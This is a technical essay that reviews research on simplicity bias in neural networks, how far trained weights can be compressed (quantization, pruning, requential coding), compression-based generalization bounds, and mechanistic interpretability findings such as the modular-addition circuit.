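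Larger networks can move from one saddle to the next in the same way. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In this framework, a function is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, such as neurons or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot) proves that when a deep ReLU network starts with small weights, the best direction for leaving the first saddle has one dominant component in each of the deeper layers.

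The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent changes a matrix of weights most along the strongest components of the gradient. Muon, a newer algorithm used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that it moves equally far along every component. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon avoids the saddles in networks without activation functions. The network then learns faster, but it learns all the components at once.

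Avoiding the saddles can change the final network as well as the speed of training. In one experiment, a network without activation functions had seven input formats and seven output formats, all connected through a shared layer. It had to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into four fixed vectors, whatever the formats, and was trained on 14 of the 49 format pairings. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its shared layer used about four components, as many as the task needs. With simplified Muon, it fit the 14 pairings equally well but failed on the others, and its shared layer used many more components. The architecture and data were the same, so the parameter-function map can't explain the difference.

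### Networks that ignore the better feature

Learning simple things first can do harm because networks don't always go on to learn more complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets on which networks don't learn the rest. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it.

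In one dataset, each example had 50 features. A single threshold on the first feature classified 95% of examples correctly, because the feature was uninformative for 10% of them and guessing got half of those right. Each of the other 49 features could separate the two classes perfectly, but this took six thresholds because the classes alternated across seven bands. Six small networks all got about 95% of test examples right. When the researchers shuffled the first feature among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. The networks could learn the bands, because they reached 100% when the first feature was missing from the data.

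The same networks were 98% to 99.9% accurate on the training examples, which is more than the first feature alone allows. They had apparently memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them.

Large image networks showed a similar bias. In one test, each image had an MNIST digit, 0 or 1, above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, and each digit always appeared with the same kind of vehicle. Networks with four well-known architectures used only the digit to classify the images. Swapping the photographs at random didn't even change the networks' confidence, although one of the architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't use the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests that when simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network effectively forgets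 the others.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" had no general and rigorous definition, so researchers chose these artificial datasets, in which the features were easy to separate. It is harder to establish how often networks ignore useful features in ordinary photographs or text.

This kind of simplicity makes a network easier to predict. Anyone who knows it uses only the digit can ignore the photograph. But high test accuracy doesn't reveal which feature a network uses, and someone who assumes it recognizes trucks will mispredict its answers when the digit and the photograph disagree.

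### When a complex feature is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when networks move on to a more complex feature. It uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the model for which model and data together take the fewest bits to state. For a model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected total is

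$$L(p) + N\,c(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $c(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to record each label, given the model's prediction ($-\log_2 q$ for a label with predicted probability $q$).

Suppose that we want to classify images into two equally common classes. A color rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label. A shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right, which leaves none. We could also use no rule and just list the labels at one bit each. (The description lengths of the two rules are invented for the example.)

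| Training examples | List the labels | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 131 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 861 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 8,163 bits | 2,000 bits |

With 100 examples, no rule is worth its cost. The color rule becomes worthwhile at about 265 examples, and the shape rule overtakes it at about 2,400. In general, a complex rule overtakes a simple one at

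$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}} - c_{\text{complex}}}.$$

The switch comes later if the complex rule takes more bits to describe, and earlier if the simple rule is less reliable.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training small networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in a colored image was below 5. In one version, the digit's shape always matched the label, while the color matched it 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many.

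In another version, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. The color and a pattern in the last column of pixels together always predicted the label, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when they had more. The extra data made them less robust, since the memorized patterns would be useless on images from other sources.

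Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The observed switches were gradual, because a network can use both features for a while.

The test measured each feature's description length by training neural networks on larger and larger samples in which only that feature was informative, then adding up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before learning was complete. A feature therefore counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. The test shows that measurements on separate features can predict which one a network will use when several predict the labels. It doesn't show that networks favor short programs in Kolmogorov's sense, because this measure of simplicity depends on the networks themselves.

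The theory may also explain the result of Shah and colleagues. In their dataset, the first feature is uninformative for 10% of examples. Switching to the bands saves one bit on each of those examples, or an average of 0.1 bits per example across the dataset. The bands are therefore worthwhile only when the number of examples is at least ten times their extra description length in bits, and the training set may have been too small for that.

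The same arithmetic suggests that large models end up complex. Over a hundred trillion tokens of training text, a feature that saves a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token saves a billion bits in total, so a good compressor would include it if describing it took fewer bits than that. If big networks behave like good compressors, we should expect them to contain an enormous number of rarely useful features, however simple the networks were early in training.

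### Fitting noise

Gradient descent will also make a network memorize data that has no pattern. In a 2017 experiment, which Rahaman and colleagues cite, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit random data with 100% accuracy.

We usually can't prove that a trained network is complex, but we can if it has memorized random labels. A list of 50,000 random ten-way labels takes about 166,000 bits, and by the counting argument it almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. Running the network on the images reproduces the list, so the network must contain nearly all of that information. The architecture and training algorithm that produce simple networks on orderly data can therefore also produce complex ones.

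The compression theory doesn't explain why gradient descent stores random labels in the model. Doing so wouldn't shorten an ideal compressor's output, since the labels take up as many bits in the model as they would in a separate list. Gradient descent stores them because that lowers the loss.

Real datasets usually combine a pattern with some noise. If 1% of the labels are wrong in a dataset of a million examples with two possible labels, listing the errors takes about 81,000 bits, and a network that fits every label has to store them. The network may still behave simply almost everywhere else. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier whose inputs each contain one mostly reliable number and a marker unique to that example. From a suitable starting point, SGD uses the markers to fit even the wrong labels, but the classifier still follows the reliable number on new examples.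 Most of such a classifier's description can be about exceptions that hardly affect its behavior on new data.

### The complexity of the weights during training

The studies so far follow the function that a network computes. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, followed the weights instead. Their method estimates the weights' Kolmogorov complexity as follows:

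1. Round each weight to an eight-bit number, after cutting off the most extreme 0.1% of values.
2. Make a grid from the first bit of every weight, another from the second bit, and so on.
3. Divide each grid into blocks of four by four bits.
4. Look up the complexity of each distinct block in a table. Other researchers made such tables by running huge numbers of tiny programs and treating the patterns that appeared most often as the simplest.
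5. Add up the values, with a small addition for repeated blocks, and divide by the result for random weights.

In networks trained to classify pictures of clothing, the estimate fell during training, and fell further with more training data. In the largest network, with 13.7 million weights, it dropped to about 5% of its starting value. When one network began to overfit, its estimate rose again. In the Pythia language models, the estimate for the first bits stayed nearly flat for much of training, then fell as the loss levelled off.

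The researchers also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It fit the training pairs within a few epochs (passes through the data), but took about 1,000 epochs to get the other pairs right. The estimated complexity stayed high during this delay, then fell once the network had generalized and kept falling.

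Grokking is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent learns simple functions first. The network memorized the answers to half the pairs and only later learned a general method, which researchers have since worked out from the weights of similar networks. The general solution is the simpler one by program length, because storing those answers takes about 31,000 bits, while a program for the rule fits in one line.

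The evidence that complexity drops is stronger than the evidence for the size of the drops, which depends heavily on how the researchers round the weights. Across 100 trained image models, the median estimate for the first bits was 89% of the value for random weights. It was 78% when they cut off fewer extreme values and 35% when they cut off none. When they are kept, a few extreme weights stretch the scale, so most of the others round to similar numbers and look orderly. The method also detects only small local patterns, and compressing the raw weights with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, showed no meaningful link with learning.

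In these studies, a new ReLU network has random, incompressible weights but usually computes a simple function. As it learns, the function becomes more complex and the weights become more regular. Neither trend establishes how short a description of the final network could be. For example, a network that behaved much like a linear classifier early in training may have gone on to store millions of bits of rare features and exceptions. A more direct test is to see how far the final weights can be compressed.

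## How far trained weights can be compressed

The size of a compressed network is an upper limit on its complexity, but "compressible" can mean several things. Engineers can store exactly the same weights in fewer bits. They can round the weights, or delete some of them, and accept slightly worse answers. They can also train a much smaller network to do the same job, or keep only the instructions for repeating the training run. These methods give very different sizes, and some of them describe a different network that performs about as well.

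### Storing the same weights in fewer bits

Most language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BFloat16. One bit records the sign, eight record the exponent (the largest power of two that is no greater than the weight's size), and seven record where the weight's size falls between that power of two and the next. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that the exponents of trained models carry only about 2.6 bits of information each, because a few values are very common. Giving those values short codes reduces the average weight to about 11 bits and keeps the model's outputs bit-for-bit identical. One model with 8 billion weights shrank from 16.06 to 11.23 gigabytes. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the limit of this approach at about 10.6 bits per weight for leading open models.

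This saving has almost nothing to do with what the network has learned. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that the exponent of a random number drawn from a bell curve carries 2.545 bits of information. In the largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, they measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits, so these weights are slightly less compressible in this way than random numbers. Random numbers compress well because most of them share a few exponents. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, about nine in ten draws have a size between 1/8 and 4, a range that uses only five of the 256 possible exponents.

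By this test, trained weights look like typical draws from a bell curve. But the test treats each weight separately, so it would miss any pattern linking one weight to another.

### Rounding and pruning

To round weights to $b$ bits, engineers choose a range, mark $2^b$ values in it (16 for 4 bits, 4 for 2 bits), and move each weight to the nearest one. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the best methods can round a trained language model to 4 bits with almost no loss in quality, but below 4 bits simple rounding degrades the model sharply.

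*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion weights on 67 tasks that required using software tools. At 8 bits per weight, the weakest model passed 19% of the tasks and the strongest 81%. All three still worked when their weights were rounded to 3 bits, but their performance collapsed at 2. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how well a model works at 3 bits depends heavily on the task, the rounding method and the model's size.

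The collapse between 4 and 2 bits is abrupt. In a test of factual recall, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) found that the correct answer dropped in the model's ranking at 4 bits but typically stayed in the top five. At 2 bits its rank fell into the thousands, and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

Average scores can also hide damage at higher precision. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which rounding a small reasoning model's weights and internal signals to 8 bits lowered its average score from 48.8% to 44.3%.

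A language model can keep most of its question-answering accuracy at 2 bits per weight. Simple rounding treats each weight separately, so a group of eight weights at 2 bits each must round to one of $4^8 = 65{,}536$ points in a regular grid. A codebook also has a fixed number of points, but they can be placed where groups of weights actually lie. Using a codebook and carefully chosen data for repairing the model, *Beyond 4 bits* produced a 2-bit model that scored 63.8% on question answering, or 90% of the original score. Simple methods scored about 29% at 2 bits, no better than guessing. The codebook model therefore kept about five-sixths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

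Training can also adapt a network to rounding. *QuEST* (2025) builds the rounding into training and gets stable results even with 1-bit weights and 1-bit internal signals, though about 4 bits gives the best performance for a given model size in bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which uses models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights, treats lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of weights, so a 1-bit network would still work but perform like a smaller one.

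Rounding also does more damage to models trained on more data, according to earlier work cited in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025). We would expect this if training gradually uses up precision that was spare at first.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that removing about half of a network's weights can roughly double its speed on suitable hardware. Removing half the weights shortens the network's description by less than half, because the description also has to record which weights were removed. If the removed weights follow no pattern, this takes one bit per original weight. A network with 4-bit weights therefore goes from 4 bits per original weight to about 3, rather than to 2.

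### Why some networks tolerate more rounding

A network tolerates rounding if many nearby weight settings work almost as well. The local learning coefficient (LLC) makes this precise. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the network's own. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

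where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less.

If there are two weights and the extra loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. With $d$ weights and a similar bowl-shaped loss, $\lambda = d/2$. But if the loss depends only on $w_1$, the good settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. The two-weight network that computes $abx$ is similar to this last case when the target is $x$, because any $a$ and $b$ with a product of 1 will do, so the good settings lie along a curve.

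Urdshals and colleagues connect the LLC to two-part codes. Suppose we want to send $n$ data points to someone who knows a network's layout but not its weights. We send a rounded version of the model, then the data, encoded with the help of the model's predictions. Finer rounding lengthens the first part and shortens the second. Their proof finds a good compromise:

1. Choose a finite set of representative models, so that every model the layout can express is within $\epsilon$ of a representative.
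2. Give each representative a code word of about $\log(V_{\text{total}}/V(\epsilon))$ bits, where $V_{\text{total}}$ is the volume of the whole weight space. Models that take up more of weight space get shorter words.
3. Make $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/n$. A coarser set would waste more and more bits on the data as $n$ grows, while a finer one would make distinctions that $n$ data points can't support.
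4. Put this $\epsilon$ into the volume formula. The code is longer than the ideal code, which uses the true probabilities of the data, by

$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

Each doubling of the data adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description. For a bowl-shaped loss, this is half a bit per weight. Neural networks can have a much smaller $\lambda$, so their descriptions can grow much more slowly than the number of weights suggests. The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and it applies in the limit of infinite data. Language models meet these conditions only loosely at best.

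A less formal argument links the LLC to ordinary rounding. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid of spacing $h$ divides weight space into cells of volume $h^d$. If a cell is no larger than $V(\epsilon)$, rounding should raise the loss by no more than about $\epsilon$, which gives

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits per weight. The weak step is that a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit. If the good settings form a long, thin valley, a cube of the same volume sticks out at the sides.

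Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at various stages of training. For each model at each stage, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This limit is generous, since a rise of 0.5 cuts the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token by about 40%. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding. Over much of training the relation was nearly linear, with $R^2$ values of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some stages.

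The relation was looser for other kinds of compression. Urdshals and colleagues also replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher LLCs could generally be compressed less this way, but in the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. The researchers also removed attention heads at random and retrained the models, but the results were too erratic to compare with the LLC.

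These straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because the LLC and the precision a model needs both rise during training and would correlate even if neither affected the other. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting precision against the training step instead of the LLC gives curves of a similar shape. A stronger test would compare models with the same amount of training but different LLCs.

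The LLC values are also only estimates, from an algorithm that takes random steps around the trained weights and records how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues warn that these estimates may be systematically biased and depend on settings that theory can't yet determine. The close fit at least suggests that the estimates measure something real.

### Smaller networks and the capacity of a weight

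A smaller network can match a larger one if the larger one has unused capacity. In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Urdshals and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which learned from the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came close to its performance. Anthropic has not published the size of either model, so we can't calculate a compression ratio. Matching performance is also a much weaker condition than computing the same function, because two networks with equal scores can make different mistakes.

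The imitator can only be so small, because memorized facts take up space. To measure how much a network can memorize, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*). The sequences have no pattern, so a network can predict them only by storing them. If a sequence takes 1,000 bits to write down without the network and 300 bits with its help, the network must hold 700 bits about it. As the dataset grows, the total number of bits stored rises until the network is full, then levels off.

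The networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits added no usable storage.

The figure varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which came from made-up facts rather than random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits with a different setup. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and found about 2 bits per weight for its largest model. All these figures are lower limits on capacity, because the weights might store more with longer or better training.

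At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights can store at most 3.6 billion bits of arbitrary facts, so it can't replace a larger network that stores 10 billion bits of them. But a language model trained on ordinary text may store far less than its capacity, since much of what it learns follows regular patterns.

Fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt a finished model to a new task, is an extreme case. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. Adjusting 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on one task. Someone who already has the original model therefore needs only a few thousand more bits to specify the fine-tuned one. This figure does not measure the complexity of the original model.

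### The recipe for a network

A network's recipe is its training code, data and random seed. AlphaZero's recipe is far shorter than its weights, but a language model's is usually far longer. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Those tokens are about 50 terabytes of text, more than 3,000 times the size of the weights.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter kind of recipe. Most of the information in a training text is irrelevant to how well the model turns out, because a different text of the same kind would have done just as well. Their method therefore describes a new training run on cheaper data:

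1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student, and the same random seed. The sender also trains a second network, the teacher, on real text.
2. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate texts. The receiver can produce the same list, because it depends only on the student and the seed.
3. The sender chooses a candidate in such a way that the chosen texts follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its number.
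4. Both sides train their student on the chosen text and repeat the process.

If the student and the teacher fully agree, the first candidate will do, and its number takes only a few bits even if the text is thousands of words long. The more they disagree, the further down the list the sender has to look. On average, the number takes about

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

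bits, where $Q$ and $P$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each text $x$. The length of the whole description is roughly the sum of these amounts over training, so it depends on how much the student has to learn, and not directly on the number of weights.

For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the description came to around 1 bit per weight. The number of bits per weight also fell as models grew. Larger models even needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues note that part of this advantage may come from the extra computation that larger models use during compression.

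So when simple rounding fails at 2 bits, the reason is probably not that the model's information doesn't fit. The comparison is indirect, however, because the short description is of the student, not the original model. That description also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets things it learned earlier.

The table applies these rates to a model with 8 billion weights.

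| Description | Size | What it gives back | Work to unpack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 128 billion bits (16 GB) | The same network | None |
| About 11 bits per weight, exact | 88 billion bits (11 GB) | The same network | Very little |
| 4 bits per weight | 32 billion bits (4 GB) | A slightly different network | Very little |
| 2 bits per weight, with a codebook | 16 billion bits (2 GB) | A noticeably worse network | Very little |
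| Requential code, at 1 bit per weight | 8 billion bits (1 GB) | A new network with a similar loss | About one training run |
| Code, seed and 15 trillion tokens | About 400 trillion bits (50 TB) | The same network, if the arithmetic is reproducible | One training run |

The rate of 1 bit per weight comes from models trained on 20 tokens per weight. The model in the example was trained on nearly 2,000, so its requential code would probably be longer.

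Nobody sends networks this way, because the sender would have to search through about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates at each step, or about $10^{301}$ if the step takes 1,000 bits. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the code's length, which is enough to establish that the short description exists. This calculation takes a little over twice the computation of ordinary training.

### Descriptions with a time limit

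AlphaZero's few pages of code are a legitimate description of its weights, but unpacking them takes thousands of hours on specialized chips. Time-bounded complexity takes this into account. For a limit of $t$ steps,

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. Raising the limit can only make the shortest description shorter. AlphaZero therefore has a whole range of complexities. If we allow a few seconds, the best description we know is a compressed file of its weights. If we allow a full training run, it is a few pages of code. ARC suggests that the way to point out the structure of such a network may be a series of programs between these extremes, each longer and faster than the one before.

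Going back to the recipe doesn't help someone who already has a language model's weights make predictions, because unpacking it means training the network again. By a standard rule that Finzi and colleagues use in their work on epiplexity, training a network with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, while running it on one token takes about $2N$. Unpacking the recipe therefore takes about as much computation as running the finished network on $3D$ tokens, or 45 trillion in the example.

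Epiplexity uses the same kind of time limit. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the program that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

among programs that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within the limit. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, and the second term is the randomness that remains for an observer with that much time.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps under each of three rules. Each rule takes only eight bits to state, so if computing time were unlimited, the three datasets would be about equally simple, apart from their random starting rows. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on Rule 30, so its output was pure noise for these models.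 On Rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

Requential coding estimates epiplexity because it measures how much a network has absorbed from its data. When Qiu and colleagues used it to compare networks, those trained on random or trivially repeating strings had absorbed very little, those trained on images much more, and those trained on text the most. By this measure, language models contain a great deal of structure that no known short, fast program can replace. A better compressor could still lower the estimates, and the proven results are much weaker. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, Finzi and colleagues could prove only that for some data, epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's size.

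### From short codes to guarantees

A short description of a network can guarantee that it will do about as well on new data as on its training data. If a program was chosen before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its error rate on $n$ random examples being more than $t$ below its true error rate is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. This bound doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because the training algorithm used the data to pick the network from an enormous number of candidates.

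The solution is to divide up the risk in advance. Fix a code, and allow a program with an $L$-bit description a chance of at most $\delta\, 2^{-L}$ of misleading us. If no code word is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1, so the chance that any program misleads us is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta\, 2^{-L}$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

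This is a simple PAC-Bayes bound. With 100,000 training examples and 99% confidence, a network with a 1,000-bit description has a true error rate at most 6 percentage points above its training error rate. With a million-bit description, the limit is 186 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first meaningful such bounds for language models by treating each document as one example. But there are relatively few documents, so the bounds worked only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treated each token as an example instead, which extended the bounds to models with 70 billion weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) tightened the bounds by accounting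 for how much the loss varies from token to token.

The latest bound, from Qiu and colleagues, puts the requential code into the 2025 formula. Leaving out a term for the variation in the loss, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new text is at most about

$$C\ln V + \sqrt{2C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{L\ln 2}{D},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Strictly, this applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model's predictions.

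With 20 training tokens per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a code of 4 bits per weight gives a gap of about 2.0, and a code of 1 bit per weight gives about 0.6. For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among all tokens has a loss of 10.8. The gap also narrows as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls, and it would shrink to zero if this trend continued indefinitely.

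The same calculation shows when a network starts to memorize. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data, the growth in code length outweighed that improvement and the guarantee weakened.

The guarantee covers only average performance on data like the training data, and it is far too weak to rule out rare failures. Suppose we want to be 99% sure that a program with no failures so far fails on fewer than one input in a billion. Even if the program can be described in only 1,000 bits, the guarantee requires about 700 billion independent examples. With a description of 8 billion bits, it requires more than five billion billion.

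Tests of lossy compression can also miss rare changes in behaviour. Engineers judge a network with rounded weights by its average loss, which hardly changes if the network answers one question in a million differently. If the original has a rare dangerous behaviour, the compressed version may lack it or have a different one.

It is also unclear how close training comes to the shortest description. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that if a short program generated the data, then of the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description will generalize. For example, if such a network is fitted to $n$ random numbers up to $N$, each labeled as prime or not, its error rate is at most a constant times $(\ln N)/n$. A network that always answered "not prime" would be wrong about once in $\ln N$ numbers, so the theorem is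 informative when $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, which is about 430 when $N$ is a billion.

But Chatterjee and Sudijono don't claim that gradient descent would find this network. The remainder tasks give reason to doubt that it would, because a ReLU network fit the training examples perfectly there and still didn't learn a one-line rule.

Even at 1 bit per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes a gigabyte to describe, which is as long as a thousand books or more. Researchers can't tell from the length alone whether that gigabyte consists of separate parts that a person could study one at a time or of tangled code like the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull, so they have to look inside the network.

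## What has been found inside trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its answers, based on its weights and internal activity. Researchers identify what individual units respond to and how units affect one another, then check their explanation by removing or altering some units. They have found compact algorithms in small networks trained on exact tasks, but mostly large numbers of narrow rules in language models.

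### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known compact algorithm comes from a network like the one in the grokking experiment. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

A clock face does the same thing for 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

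The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

The angle for 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, and the angle for 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by $\cos(A+B-C)$, where $C$ is that answer's angle. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less.

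But the margin is small, because 1 and 3 both score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and adds up the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second circle, with steps of 150°, to the clock.

| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
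|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 or 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

Researchers can find each step of this method in the weights and confirm it by deleting parts of the network. The circles are missing while the network is only memorizing and appear around the time it starts to get new sums right. By then the network already fits the training data, so it is mainly weight decay that keeps changing the weights.

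### The case for program synthesis

Zach Furman's January 2026 essay on program synthesis treats modular addition as an example of what deep learning does in general. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could take the whole input and look up the answer.

Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between its neurons. Neurons in early layers respond to edges, and neurons in later layers respond to parts of objects. A neuron that detects cars gets its input from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognize faces, buildings and many other things.

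Furman also has a more general argument, based on how hard it is to approximate an arbitrary function. For smooth functions of $d$ inputs, keeping the error below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\epsilon^{-d/r}$$

parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, an error of 0.1 and $r = 2$, that is $10^{50}$. Photographs have far more than 100 inputs, yet networks with a few million weights can classify them, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is composition. If a circuit of logic gates can solve a problem efficiently, so can a network of reasonable size. There are also functions that a deep network can compute in steps but that would take a shallow network exponentially many weights.

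This argument establishes that real tasks have structure, but as Furman acknowledges, the structure needn't be compositional. Different networks trained on the same task also often develop similar internal activity, and a linear transformation can convert one network's activity into another's. Furman suggests that the networks are converging on the same few effective programs. But their activity might also be similar because they learned from the same photographs, even if neither network contains anything like an algorithm.

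Clean results like the one for modular addition are very rare, which is the most obvious objection to the hypothesis. In reply, Furman cites a study that applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games. The researchers recorded from single transistors and disabled them one at a time, but couldn't work out how the chip processes information, even though it certainly runs programs. Similarly, a network could contain a program whose parts don't correspond to single neurons. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a readable network counts as evidence for the hypothesis and an unreadable one doesn't count against it.

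Furman considers two other problems unsolved. First, programs are discrete but weights are continuous. We can gradually change a network's weights until it runs a different program, and there may be no point at which a subroutine suddenly appears. So nobody has a precise definition of which program a given setting of the weights contains. Second, known methods of searching for short programs take exponential time, and it is unclear how gradient descent could do the same job so quickly using only local information. Furman suspects that the parameter-function map explains this and that the choice of training algorithm matters less. But in the Muon experiment, changing only the algorithm stopped a network from generalizing, which is evidence against this view.

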